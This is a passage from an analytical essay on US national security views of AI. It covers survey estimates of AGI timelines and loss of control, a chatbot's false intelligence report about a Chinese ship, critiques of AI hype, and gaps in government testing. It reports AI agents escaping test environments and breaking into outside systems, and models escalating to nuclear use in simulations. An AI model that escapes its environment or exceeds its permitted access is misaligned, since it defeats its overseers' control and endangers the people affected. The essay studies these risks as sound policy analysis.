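Neither extreme is believable, so suppose instead that the people who did not answer are half as likely as the respondents to expect AGI by 2035, or 40 per cent. That adds about 96 people to the 89, giving 185 out of 350, a bare majority of 53 per cent. There is no majority if the figure among the 239 non-respondents is below about 36 per cent. This could well be so, because someone who finds AGI far-fetched has less reason to spend most of an hour estimating when it will come. But many people ignore surveys simply because they are busy.

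Even answers from all 350 people would not represent the security establishment, because the institute chose them for their expertise. The list probably left out the rear admiral who wants sonar software for her fleet, along with most of the people who negotiate contracts, command ships or interpret satellite pictures. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues accept that their sample probably over-represents people who already see AI as an important policy issue. The report's less careful foreword, by the institute's chief executive and a retired Air Force general, describes the sample size as designed to keep the group from being "overly biased in either direction". But inviting ten times as many people from the same circle of contacts would have measured that circle's opinion more precisely without removing the bias.

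The respondents' comments suggest they are unusual in their field. Nearly all agreed that the national security world underestimates how fast AI is advancing. One wrote that the security enterprise "does not yet feel the AGI". If they are right, a random sample of their colleagues would have given later dates.

The survey does establish the narrower point that dozens of people with experience of government, some of it at a high level, expect human-level AI within ten years and consider loss of control a serious possibility. These beliefs are no longer confined to AI companies and campaigners. Surveying informed people was also the right way to find out what they think, and they are hard to reach. *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026) reports that Bridget Williams of the Forecasting Research Institute, a co-author,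 said at the launch that her organisation had struggled to reach this group in the past.

The press was sometimes more careful than the institute. DiMolfetta's (2026) article for the trade site Nextgov, *Dozens of current, former officials see at least a 10% chance humans*, has a headline that refers to dozens of officials and makes no claim about the community as a whole. Cybersecurity Dive called the report a snapshot of the fears and expectations behind AI policy conversations, which is about right, since most respondents take part in those conversations.

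### Out of control, but no catastrophe

The answers on control and on catastrophe are hard to reconcile. Take a respondent who sees a 33 per cent chance of AI operating outside human control within ten years, and a 3 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050. If catastrophe could come only through loss of control, and people who kept control for ten years would keep it until 2050, then catastrophe would follow a loss of control 3 times in 33, or one time in eleven. Dropping either assumption lowers that figure, because terrorists could also use AI to kill millions and people could also lose control after the first ten years. So this respondent believes that at least ten losses of control in eleven would kill fewer than 10 million people.

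Some respondents almost certainly thought loss of control was a real possibility but catastrophe was very unlikely. At least half of the group put loss of control at 33 per cent or more, while only 40 per cent, according to the Institute for Security and Technology, gave catastrophe even a 5 per cent chance. So at least a tenth must have put loss of control at 33 per cent or more and catastrophe below 5 per cent, and the true number is probably a good deal higher.

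The wording of the question may partly explain the answers. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe it as a question about AI that "operates outside human control", which can mean many things. *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*, a Eurasia Review opinion piece on AI in defence, distinguishes between an unauthorised action, a failed attempt to intervene and a system that nobody can bring back under control. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the safety organisation Apollo Research, also treat loss of control as a matter of degree. A respondent who pictured a software agent ignoring an instruction could reasonably answer 90 per cent, while one who pictured machines seizing power might answer 5.

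The spread of the answers fits this account. They cluster at the high and low ends, with relatively few near the median of 33 per cent. Two groups who interpreted the question differently would produce that pattern, but so would two groups who understood it the same way and disagreed, as AI researchers do.

The press release makes the wording explanation harder to accept. It describes the question as one about AI operating beyond human control "with no way to regain it". If respondents read those words, an agent that a technician can switch off does not count. But even a permanent loss of control need not be deadly. For example, people might put up with a self-copying program for years as an expensive nuisance, even if nobody could ever fully clear it from the world's computers.

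The two questions also had different formats. For loss of control, people typed a number between 0 and 100. For catastrophe, they picked from a list of ranges, at least two of which were below 5 per cent. Such a list makes small answers seem normal, while people tend to fill an empty box with round numbers such as 10 or 50. This could explain some of the gap without anyone holding an odd belief.

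Many respondents may also expect a loss of control to be survivable, and some evidence supports this. Several wrote about human oversight gradually wearing away, and one worried about "what human skills atrophied", which would not obviously kill anyone. Of the 42 people who answered an optional section on cybersecurity, none were highly confident that operators could regain control of an AI system that exceeded its limits in cyberspace, but 28 per cent were somewhat confident. Another 48 per cent thought it would depend entirely on how people had built and deployed the system, and 26 per cent were not confident or thought it might be impossible. Even an accident that killed a million people would count as survivable here, because it would not meet the survey's definition of a catastrophe.

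Wording and format probably explain more of the gap than optimism does, but to settle it, someone would need to ask each person what they had pictured. Until someone does, 33 per cent is a poor figure to quote as the chance of an AI takeover.

The institute's own staff have misquoted it in another way. According to the press release, "33% expected that scenario to occur", but 33 per cent was the median probability respondents gave, not the share who expected the event. That share is not published. However, a quarter of respondents gave 75 per cent or more and half gave 33 per cent or less, so between a quarter and a half thought loss of control more likely than not. Mauro records the lead author saying at the launch that respondents were "very confident" that AI would operate outside human control within ten years, although the median respondent thought it probably would not.

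The survey opened soon after Anthropic revealed Claude Mythos, a model that is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and some respondents said they had shortened their forecasts in recent months. It closed on 15 July, six days before OpenAI disclosed the first of that summer's incidents in which AI agents broke out of their test environments. The lead author was sure that the incidents would have changed the results. They might have changed the answers about control more than the answers about catastrophe, since the agents clearly exceeded their limits but killed no one.

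### Other surveys

Nobody else has asked a similar group the same questions, so every comparison involves different people, a different definition or both. The Atlantic Council's *Global Foresight 2036* describes the poll closest in timing, which surveyed 447 strategists and forecasters from 72 countries in November and December 2025. In that poll, 58 per cent expected AGI by 2036, according to IFLScience's *450 Experts Predict What The World Will Be Like In 2036*. Among the American security professionals, 80 per cent expected it by 2035. The Americans answered about six months later, in a period of fast progress, and most of them work on AI. Either fact could explain much of the difference. Although 63 per cent of the strategists expected a worse world in ten years, 56 per cent thought AI's own effect would be positive.

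The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that a panel of AI specialists gave a median date of 2050 for AGI, 18 years after the security professionals' date. But the panel was asked when more than half of its members would agree that AGI exists, and experts can go on arguing about whether something counts as AGI long after it has begun to do people's jobs. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues write that their respondents' dates are close to those of professional forecasters, but they cite the AI Futures Project, which expects fast progress, and a question on the forecasting site Metaculus about "weakly general" AI, a lower standard than their own.

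AI researchers surveyed in late 2023 expected human-level AI by 2047, according to PYMNTS's *AI Experts Predict Human-Level Intelligence Could Arrive by 2047*, and put the chance of AI wiping out humanity at 5 per cent, as Gizmodo reported. The security professionals, surveyed later, expect AGI 15 years sooner, but most of them put the chance of extinction below 1 per cent. The two groups answered under different conditions, and the researchers' 2047 estimate is certainly out of date, but the comparison suggests that people can expect AGI soon without expecting doom. People who have spent careers on wars and nuclear weapons may find it hard to imagine a disaster with no survivors.

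The definition of catastrophe can affect a headline even more. In 2026 researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland asked 272 AI experts to assess 24 kinds of AI risk over five years. The experts gave 18 of them at least a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome, according to Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026). The study counted as catastrophic any event with more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses (which one bad hurricane can cause), or comparable but less tangible harm. This broad definition helps make the result sound far more alarming than that of the security survey, in which only 26 per cent of people gave catastrophe at least a 10 per cent chance over a period almost five times as long.

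TechTarget's *MIT study warns of major AI risk. Is governance keeping up?* explains that the study used the Delphi technique, in which experts answer, see anonymous feedback on the group's answers, and then answer again. This is better in one respect than a single round of questions, because people can correct a misreading or reconsider, but it can also produce agreement that comes partly from conformity. The security professionals answered only once, so both their disagreements and their misunderstandings remain in the results.

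The security professionals doubted that their institutions were ready to provide the safeguards they wanted. The Council on Foreign Relations, another think tank, found a similar concern when it surveyed 350 foreign policy experts about AI up to 2035. Brandt and Segal write in *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future* that the experts disagreed on nearly everything except that no one is prepared to govern what may be coming.

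Fear of misuse extends beyond AI policy specialists. In April 2026 the contractor Booz Allen Hamilton polled 105 federal officials who make decisions about computing and cybersecurity. ExecutiveBiz's *Booz Allen Survey Finds Federal Agentic AI Trust Gap* reports that 79 per cent were very or extremely worried about adversaries using AI to speed up cyber attacks in the next 12 to 18 months. Booz Allen sells cybersecurity to the government, so it had a commercial interest in the answer, but the officials' main worry matches the one that the policy specialists ranked first. Even so, 58 per cent said that their agencies had deployed AI agents or were trying them out, though only 28 per cent were highly confident of doing so securely.

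Surveys of serving officers have mostly been about trust in AI as a tool. In October 2023 Paul Lushenko of the US Army War College ran an experiment to find out what makes officers trust AI in strategic decisions, reported in *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko 2026). The participants were officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges, which prepare them for senior posts. Each officer judged imaginary AI systems whose features varied at random, so that Lushenko could work out how much each feature affected the judgement. This method, called a conjoint design, can reveal preferences that officers would not admit to if asked directly, or do not know they have.

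Lushenko (2024) reported in *Trust but verify*, an earlier account of his research on the US military, that service members generally questioned the merits of teaming up with machines in an imagined war against a near-equal power. Their trust depended on the machine's technical specifications, how effective they thought it was and whether regulators oversaw it. The technology they were judging is now three years old. Their doubts also differ in kind from those of the 111 security professionals. An officer who distrusts a targeting system because it may pick the wrong target is worried that AI is not good enough, and may still dismiss every prediction of AGI as hype.

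## What people mean when they call AI hype

An officer who calls AI hype may mean only that the software she uses keeps making mistakes. A colleague in the budget office may mean that a company has invented a deadline to win a contract, and an academic adviser may mean that no machine will ever understand war. Evidence for one of these claims often doesn't support the others.

Critics in and around the security establishment who call AI hype make six different claims, though few make all of them. They argue that current systems fail in real operations, that AGI is too vague an idea to guide policy, that companies move their forecasts earlier to make money, that institutions absorb technology too slowly for AI to translate into military power soon, that war requires judgement that machines lack, and that loss of control is science fiction that distracts people from ordinary dangers.

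### Current systems fail in real operations

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, American commanders received an intelligence report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. Aircraft were in the air and armed personnel were getting ready to board the ship when officials rechecked the intelligence and found that a chatbot had misidentified the cargo. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported the incident for CNN on 18 September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

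According to The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war*, an analyst at Special Operations Command gave a chatbot details of the Chinese ship's manifest, secret signals intelligence and public information, and the chatbot reached the wrong conclusion. The analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report. That step may have done as much harm as the first, because the result now looked like any other report. Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* points out that military decision-makers are used to treating documents in that format as reliable.

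The story depends on four anonymous sources, and the Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions. One source called the report "entirely false", and another said it "almost started a war". Perfil's *Estados Unidos estuvo a punto de abordar un barco chino* says more cautiously that the public evidence cannot show whether a boarding would have led to a clash. Nobody has published the names of the ship and the chatbot, the exact date, or what the ship was really carrying.

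The incident fits an argument that critics had been making for years. Language models sometimes state falsehoods with complete confidence, errors that researchers call hallucinations. These are hard to spot in military work, where much of the material is secret and incomplete. A vendor's demonstration won't reveal the problem, since the vendor chooses the example. Critics conclude that AI is much less useful in war than its sellers claim. In *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray*, a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, O'Shaughnessy (2023) already complained that impressive systems made up basic facts and could not cope with unfamiliar events. *DoD's AI Balancing Act*, which Panter and a co-author wrote for the Council on Foreign Relations, describes companies that market language models as ready to replace human analysts immediately in sensitive intelligence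 work.

To refute this claim, someone would have to show that AI makes serious errors no more often than human analysts do on the same work. That is not a very high standard, since American analysts wrongly concluded in 2002 that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. But the accounts of the ship incident contain no error rate for either. TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'* reports that more than 1.3 million Pentagon personnel used GenAI.mil, the department's AI service, within five months and typed in tens of millions of prompts. If they typed 30 million, and one in a million led to a false report as serious as the one about the ship, there would be 30 such reports in five months. CNN's sources said that similar hallucinations had turned up elsewhere in the intelligence agencies, but did not say how many.

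Some failures that look like AI's fault start with bad data. In another 2026 case, the US military used AI to pick thousands of targets and missed a note that one of them was a school. The Decoder traces part of the problem to outdated databases, and some targeting experts think more AI would help, for example by checking each target against a public service such as Google Maps. Fortune (2024) describes an older success, in which a Silicon Valley firm working for the government well before ChatGPT used AI to track Chinese fentanyl trafficking in unclassified data and did far better than humans alone.

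Panter also accuses people who warn about military AI of hype. In several studies, ordinary language models put in charge of imaginary crises had escalated unpredictably, often to nuclear weapons. Panter and his co-author ran a counter-study in which they told the models to "be cautious" or to consider de-escalation, and the models escalated much less. This result is only partly reassuring. The earlier escalation was not a fixed property of the models, but whether a model recommends nuclear war can depend on a couple of words in its instructions.

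The claim is right as a warning about reliability but badly out of date about what AI can do, since AI now proves theorems that had defeated mathematicians for more than a century. Both can be true because a mathematician can check a proof line by line, while the officers who received the report about the ship had no quick way to check its cargo. The Pentagon should therefore find out which of its uses of AI produce results it can check quickly, and Panter recommends that it build its own staff to test vendors' claims.

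### AGI is too vague to guide policy

The White House's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, did not contain the term AGI. *Stop Obsessing Over AGI* (2025), a commentary from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a defence think tank, called this a good thing. It described AGI as an arbitrary term that might interest people in the industry but had no bearing on the core questions of national policy.

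A goal can guide policy only if people can tell when they have reached it, and nobody agrees on what would count as reaching AGI. So AGI cannot serve as the finish line of a race or the trigger for an emergency plan. Foreign Affairs made this argument in a 2025 essay, which Vandenbroeck reposted as *The Cost of the AGI Delusion*. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two prominent sceptics, call treating AGI as a milestone "seductive but misguided" in a passage that the Berkman Klein Center (2025) quotes.

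Some of the best evidence for this claim comes from the companies. The New Republic's *AI Execs Are Demanding Government Support* notes that Sam Altman called AGI "weakly defined" in prepared Senate testimony, and in August 2025 he said it was not a useful concept. According to the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, OpenAI and Microsoft had a definition of AGI based on $100 billion in profit, which a popular enough product might meet without being especially clever. Programmable Mutter's *The twilight of tech unilateralism* mentions that even Eric Schmidt argued in a 2025 article with Selina Xu that people should stop obsessing over AGI. Schmidt had chaired the AI commission, and his think tank had expected "the next level of AGI" during that same year. So a person can hold this claim and still be very enthusiastic about AI.

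The objection that AGI is too vaguely defined to be useful would fail if officials in different agencies could apply one definition to the same model, get the same answer, and know from it what to do. No definition since 2025 comes close to allowing this. Congress told the Pentagon's new committee to forecast AGI but did not define it, and sensible aides can still give an admiral different dates for its arrival.

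Governments often act on vague ideas, usually by replacing them with something they can measure. They can test whether a model can help a novice make a pathogen, or can break into a network by itself, without defining AGI. The 2024 memorandum ordered tests of roughly this kind. The vagueness of the term is therefore a good reason to stop promising to win a race to AGI, but it does little to justify ending preparations for the abilities that people use the word to describe.

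One critic, Jon Lindsay, goes further and says that AGI is not coming. He teaches at Georgia Tech and writes about cybersecurity and war. *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* (Lindsay 2025) puts the chance of AGI in 2027, 2030 or even 2041 at "approximately zero". The title compares predictions of AGI to religious prophecies of the end times and to excrement. The essay first objects that definitions of AGI are "all over the map". Estimating a probability requires a definition, though, and Lindsay chooses a very strict one, a single system that exceeds human cognitive abilities in all areas.

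A number near zero is defensible for 2027 under that definition. It is much harder to defend for 2041, which was 16 years away when Lindsay wrote, and it has little bearing on the forecasts that many officials hear. Shane Legg's "minimal AGI" sets a far lower bar, so a general can't rebut Legg's forecast by quoting Lindsay's number.

Lindsay also argues that stories about AGI contradict themselves and can therefore support any conclusion. In logic, anything follows from a contradiction. If P is true, then "P or Q" is true whatever Q is, and if P is also false, Q must be true. His main example is the last book by Henry Kissinger, the former secretary of state, written with Schmidt and others. They predict that leaders will no longer be able to trust their best intelligence, but also that machines will kill with little uncertainty. Both can be true, because a general can be unsure what the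 enemy intends while his own missiles hit exactly what he aims them at. Lindsay has found loose writing in the book, which is a reason to read it sceptically, but no strict contradiction.

### Companies bring the date forward for money

Lindsay's suspicion of motives is easier to share. He quotes forecasts that investment in American data centres will reach $3 trillion by 2029, and points out that predictions of an AI paradise and of an AI apocalypse both help to sell products. He argues that warnings that China or Russia might win also benefit the contractors and Pentagon buying offices behind expensive AI weapons. O'Sullivan, in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, describes technology leaders who present godlike AI as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can make it safe. Lawfare pointed out at the time that when Leopold Aschenbrenner published his forecast of AGI by 2027,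 he was also raising millions of dollars for an investment fund based on the same thesis.

One argument for discounting what AI companies say is that the people who predict AGI soonest tend to be building it or investing in it. Predicting an early date brings them capital, customers and government help. Outsiders also can't easily check their predictions, because the best evidence is inside the companies.

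Talk of future danger can also protect a company's present products. O'Shaughnessy gave two examples from 2023. Altman proposed to Congress that the government license AI models, but he said the scheme was "not for what these models are capable of today" and brushed off questions about privacy and copyright. The White House negotiated voluntary commitments with AI companies that covered only models more powerful than any that existed at the time. A company could accept both without changing the products it already sold.

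A company's motive to sell doesn't by itself show that its forecast is wrong, since the product may work. The charge of hype would be weaker if people with nothing to sell gave similar dates, or if the companies' dated predictions came true. Most of the security professionals who answered the 2026 survey don't work for AI companies, and their median date for AGI was 2032, which is later than the companies' earliest dates but still close. Their estimates aren't fully independent evidence, because they read what the companies say.

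Most of the dated predictions have not reached their deadlines. In September 2024 Senator Blumenthal cited a forecast of one to three years, which runs until September 2027. Shortly before the January 2025 inauguration, Altman told Donald Trump that AGI would arrive during Trump's term, which ends in January 2029. The one prediction whose deadline has passed came from Schmidt's think tank, which expected its next level of AGI by the end of 2025. In November 2026 Legg was still giving odds on whether something similar would arrive before 2028, so by his reckoning the think tank's forecast was too early.

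The doubters' forecasts have fared worse. O'Shaughnessy warned in 2023 that progress might stall as data and money ran short. The Foreign Affairs essay listed shallow reasoning among the weaknesses that had persisted in the best models since 2022, and about a year later a model helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. *Sprinters, Marathoners & Skeptics on the Future of AI & Power* (Webster, 2025) doubted that AGI was near, but admitted that recent progress had consistently outstripped experts' forecasts. Webster also explains that some weapons makers have a commercial reason to hope that AGI is hype, because a government that went all out for AGI might have to cut back or cancel its next fighter aircraft or attack submarine.

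Officials are right to discount a company's predicted dates and ask for the evidence behind them. But an official who moves every such date back by decades is also making a forecast, and forecasts of that sort have recently been inaccurate.

### Institutions absorb technology slowly

Webster divides people who work on AI and national security into three camps. "Sprinters" expect AGI soon and think that whoever gets it first may lead permanently. "Marathoners" expect AI to spread unevenly, one sector at a time, and Webster considers them the largest group among experts in both the United States and China. "Skeptics" think AGI is decades away, if it comes at all. The claim that adoption will be slow comes mainly from the marathoners, though many skeptics share it.

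The best statement of this view is the Foreign Affairs essay, which argues from history. Alessandro Volta invented the battery in 1799, but practical alternating current came only in the late 1880s, and most homes didn't get power outlets until many years after that. No single country or company captured the benefits. Nikolaus Otto built his engine in Germany in 1876, but Ford, an American company that was better at production, led the early car market. If AI follows the same pattern, the country that uses it best will gain more than the country that invents the best model, because AI's effects on power between states will depend on thousands of organisations that have to retrain staff, clean up data and change how they work.

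The essay also cites some estimates from business that more than 80 per cent of AI projects fail to deliver results, and industry surveys reporting that 88 per cent of pilot projects never reach regular use. On these figures, adoption is wasteful but not necessarily slow, since an organisation that tries ten things and keeps one may still change quickly.

A military that gained a large advantage within a year or two of getting a new model would refute the claim, but there is no public case of this. However, 1.3 million people used GenAI.mil within five months, over 40 per cent of the Pentagon's three million military and civilian personnel. That is much faster than electricity spread, because language models reach users over existing networks, whereas electricity needed new wires to every building.

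The ability to use the tools well spreads slowly. The Pentagon's strategy of January 2026 ordered that AI reach personnel at every level of classification, but officials told CNN that there was still no single set of standards for checking what it produced. Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report ‘Almost Started A War’* cites sources who said some younger analysts trusted the tools too readily. The ship incident therefore counts against the comforting version of this claim, in which slow institutions give everyone time to adapt, because people were using AI in wartime intelligence before their organisation had worked out how to check it.

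The claim also doesn't cover people who have no large institution to reform. A small group of hackers can adopt a new model in an afternoon. And no ministry had adopted OpenAI's agents when they broke out of their test environment in July 2026.

Webster recommended the marathoner's approach in August 2025, mainly because it was the easiest to change later. If the sprinters are wrong, the country wastes hundreds of billions of dollars and China may pull ahead in industry. If the sceptics are wrong, the country falls behind in a technology whose advantages compound. He rated the sceptics' approach the worst for risk because it has few hedges. This argument about risk is stronger than his forecast, since it would still apply if AGI were quite unlikely.

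### War needs a judgement that machines lack

Military planners often describe a decision as a loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. Lindsay accepts that machines now do a good deal of this. Sensors observe, automated weapons act, and AI fills in missing data by statistical prediction. But someone still has to settle what the whole effort is for, which risks are worth taking and when to stop. Lindsay calls this judgement and says that it "remains as much a human function as it was in the Bronze Age". He argues that a machine has no stake in the causes people are prepared to kill and die for, drawing on the philosopher John Haugeland, who wrote in 1979 that the trouble with AI is that "computers don't give a damn". He concludes that armies which automate more will depend more on people to supply the judgement that machines lack.

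Some people who call AI hype may mean that machines make worse decisions than commanders do in confusing situations. Experiments could refute that, for instance by comparing how staffs with and without AI perform in the same war games. The claim is roughly true on present evidence, since AI still does best where someone can check the answer. But it applies to today's models, which are improving quickly.

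The claim that machines lack judgement might instead mean that nothing they do counts as judgement, however good their decisions are, because they don't care how things turn out. No experiment could refute that, and it may well be correct. But a chess program doesn't care whether it wins and still beats every human player. If a future system could plan a cyber campaign better than any human staff, its indifference wouldn't make the defenders safer. Lindsay's "approximately zero" depends heavily on this second meaning, so we can infer little from it about how capable machines will become.

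The ship incident supports the practical side of his argument. Officials stopped the operation by asking where the intelligence came from, but the analyst had missed the error, and others had started planning a boarding based on it. People in the loop help only if they are able and willing to check, and they may be getting worse at checking. Defense One (2026) describes new research suggesting that people who rely on AI for a task can lose some of their ability to do it, and reports little sign that the Pentagon was doing anything about this. Admiral Pierre Vandier, the NATO commander in charge of modernising the alliance's forces, said that using AI changes how people use their brains and that they must be able to criticise what it shows them.

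Months before the incident, Lindsay had listed the "normal" problems that worried him more than superintelligence, including overoptimism about what automated systems can do and officers who become illiterate through depending on AI. That list did better as a forecast of what would go wrong in 2026 than his forecast about AGI is likely to do. It also makes the claim about judgement a warning. If war needs human judgement and AI tools are weakening it, the armed forces have a serious problem even with the AI they already own.

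### Loss of control is science fiction that distracts from ordinary dangers

Zweibelson, who takes the danger of superintelligence seriously, writes that until recently strategists and military experts could "chortle and snort" at people who warned about it. O'Shaughnessy made the case against such warnings more politely in a 2023 commentary, arguing that claims about superintelligence depend on uncertain assumptions, above all that recent progress will continue and that skill at some tasks leads to general intelligence. O'Shaughnessy also argued that policymakers have limited time, money and political capital, so devoting more of them to a speculative danger leaves less for addressing disinformation, unreliable software, lost jobs and violations of civil rights.

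The ship incident gave this argument new life. Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, an article for The Intercept, complained that the technology world was too busy dreaming up imaginary doomsdays to pay attention to a real one. The AI researchers Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender made a similar case in The Guardian, according to Slashdot's *Error-Prone AI Nearly Sparked World War Three Last Month* (2026). (That headline moves an incident from the spring to September and promotes it to a world war, so critics of hype are not immune to it.)

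People who call AI hype may believe that loss of control is fiction, that worrying about it does harm, or both.

The first has become much harder to maintain. O'Shaughnessy allowed that evidence might one day emerge that superintelligence was more than science fiction. Superintelligence has not arrived, but a limited form of the behaviour that worried people has. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reports that in the summer of 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had gone rogue and broken into outside systems. CNAS, which had told Washington to stop obsessing over AGI, published a commentary by Ruby Scanlon and Janet Egan titled *Washington Can't Afford to Ignore AI's Warning Shot*. The two positions are consistent, because people can recognise that a program has left the environment its makers put it in without defining AGI. These incidents fall far short of a machine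 that nobody can stop, but officials can no longer dismiss AI systems evading their limits as fiction.

Showing distraction would require evidence that attention to one danger reduced the effort against another. The commitments of 2023, which left existing products alone, are a fair example. The ship incident is a weaker one, because nobody has suggested that fear of superintelligence kept the analyst from checking the chatbot's answer. Some intelligence officials told CNN that the rapid spread of AI was putting analysts under pressure to produce and share reports faster. That pressure came from people who wanted to use AI more because they feared falling behind China.

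The remedies also overlap. A government that employs people who can test a model, and insists that someone can always stop it, protects itself against both a false intelligence report and an agent that exceeds its instructions. The two dangers do compete for the time of ministers, senators and journalists. Critics are right that stories about the end of the world tend to get more of that time, even though the lack of a standard for checking intelligence is easier to fix.

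### How much worry the claims leave

If true, some of these claims would remove far more of the case for concern than others. The table compares each claim with the three main arguments about danger.

| If this is true | Misuse is | Instability between states is | Loss of control is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current systems fail in operations | Less likely, though an attacker can keep trying | Still likely, since a false report can cause a clash | Less likely for now, since evading people takes competence |
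| AGI is too vague | Unaffected | Unaffected, since states can race towards a vague goal | Unaffected |
| Companies bring dates forward | Perhaps further off | Unaffected if governments believe the dates | Perhaps further off |
| Institutions absorb technology slowly | Unaffected for small groups | Less likely to be sudden | Less likely in government, unaffected inside AI companies |
| War needs human judgement | Unaffected, since the attacker has judgement | Less likely to come from fully automated war | Unaffected, unless resisting people takes judgement too |
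| Loss of control is science fiction | Unaffected | Unaffected | Ruled out |

Only the last claim rules out any of the dangers, and it rules out just one. Someone could accept the other five and still think AI is the most serious security problem of the decade.

Richard Danzig, the former secretary of the navy, comes close to calling AI hype. In ChinaTalk's *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber*, an interview recorded in July 2025, he says he is sceptical about the concept of AGI and even of superintelligence. He prefers to call AI "spiky", a word he takes from Dave Aitel of OpenAI, because it advances quickly at some tasks and slowly at others. He doesn't expect AGI to arrive like the Messiah and sweep everything else away, and he thinks much depends on how people and institutions absorb it. An official who wanted support for the hype view could quote all of this accurately.

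But in the interview, Danzig urges speed. He compares AI to the move from feudalism to capitalism, which took two centuries, and thinks that changes of similar importance could now happen in less than a decade. His main example is software, where AI can automate both attack and defence. People argue about which side will benefit more, but Danzig says that this matters less than which country automates them first. A country that repairs its systems before its enemies can attack them is much safer, and one that plants hidden weaknesses in its enemies' systems can deter them. He calls this advantage significant but perishable, so a government that waits will lose it whether or not anyone ever builds AGI.

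Danzig thinks belief in AGI can even be an excuse for doing nothing, since there seems little point in reforming anything before AGI arrives if it is going to change everything. He saw the same habit in the 1990s, when he wanted to vaccinate some troops against anthrax. Some members of the military's Joint Staff preferred to wait for a vaccine against all possible biological threats, and he needed a Nobel laureate to tell them that this was a fantasy. He says the Defense Department has already woken up to AI and now needs "to get out of bed".

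His co-interviewer Teddy Collins, who helped write the 2024 memorandum, had run into the opposite problem. Officials told Collins that they completely understood how important AI was, then described a well-defined process that it might speed up by 30 per cent in the next 18 months. Collins wanted them to think about much larger changes. Danzig agreed that this was a problem too. He recalled that when the personal computer appeared, his law firm thought it would be great for word processing.

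Danzig's position is consistent, and later events supported his choice of example. Nine months after the interview, Anthropic revealed Claude Mythos, whose skill at breaking into software was the kind of spike in ability he had expected in that area. He argues that the best way to prepare for an uncertain future is to build expertise and ties with the AI companies now, much as the White House argued in 2016 that work on ordinary problems would also prepare it for stranger ones. This holds for most of what he wants, but adopting AI quickly doesn't teach a department how to stop a system that resists being stopped. When discussing priorities, Danzig complained that the companies worried about jailbreaks and biological attacks but didn't really focus on national security.

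## Why the hype view survives inside security institutions

In 2016, most AI researchers agreed with officials who dismissed talk of very powerful AI. That stopped being true some years ago, yet nearly all the professionals surveyed in 2026 thought their own field was underestimating the pace of progress. The way security institutions hire, test, buy, plan and promote may explain much of this. There is strong evidence that these practices exist, but much less that they cause disbelief, because hardly anyone has asked the doubters for their reasons.

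### Claims that nobody can check

Suppose an AI company tells a defence official that its next model can break into well-guarded networks. Ideally, she asks a colleague to test the claim. If no colleague can, she has to decide whether to take the company's word for it. Dismissing the claim is probably safer for her career. If she spends $50 million on a threat that never appears, auditors will ask why, but if she dismisses a real threat that every other office also missed, few people will blame hers.

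Such colleagues are scarce. The Pentagon made AI expertise a priority for its workforce in 2018, according to GAO, which audits the government for Congress. Five years later, GAO found that the department still couldn't fully identify which of its people worked on AI, so it couldn't forecast how many more it would need, MeriTalk reported. Pay is part of the problem. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told a House committee in July 2026 that people who can test AI models could easily earn more in private companies, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

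The Pentagon's capacity to test weapons has also shrunk. In May 2025 the Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered staff cuts at the office that oversees tests of major weapons. He argued that this would save $300 million a year and remove redundant work that slowed weapons delivery, according to Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon’s Independent Test Office* (2025). CBS News' *Layoffs loom at Pentagon-funded think tank after Hegseth slashes weapons-testing office* reported that the think tank supporting the office had to stop its work too. The office oversaw 173 weapons programmes. Auditors for GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) interviewed the remaining staff, who now had more programmes each, programmes in unfamiliar fields, or both. This is indirect evidence about AI, since the office deals with weapons in general, but the same smaller staff would oversee tests of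 any weapon that depended on AI.

The Pentagon division that oversees the responsible use of AI had filled 3 of its 10 posts by February 2026, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). Officials told auditors they were unlikely to fill the rest during a reorganisation. A council meant to spread good practice across the department did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, according to *GAO*, The Vanguard USA's article on the same audit.

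The government's main AI testing centre, CAISI in the Commerce Department, had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, according to Edwards (2026), in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*. Some were of unreleased models, and companies often supplied versions with the safeguards reduced or removed. But few officials learn the results, which don't seem to influence decisions much. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* recounts how the government forced Anthropic to withdraw its Mythos and Fable models in June. The centre appears to have tested Mythos days earlier, yet the decision came out of a contest between presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. That month the administration also stopped the centre from publishing its assessments. In November the centre still had no permanent head, and its budget was $10 million a year,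 according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). An intelligence officer who wants to check a company's warning can no longer look up the government's assessment.

Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led the Pentagon's early work on AI, and Philip Reiner of the Institute for Security and Technology consider the lack of independent testing a central gap. In their foreword to the survey report by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, they argue that such testing could resolve the disagreement about loss of control. They add that people who misjudge AI err in both directions, treating it as a war-winning weapon in one field and dismissing it in another.

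### Sellers with a history

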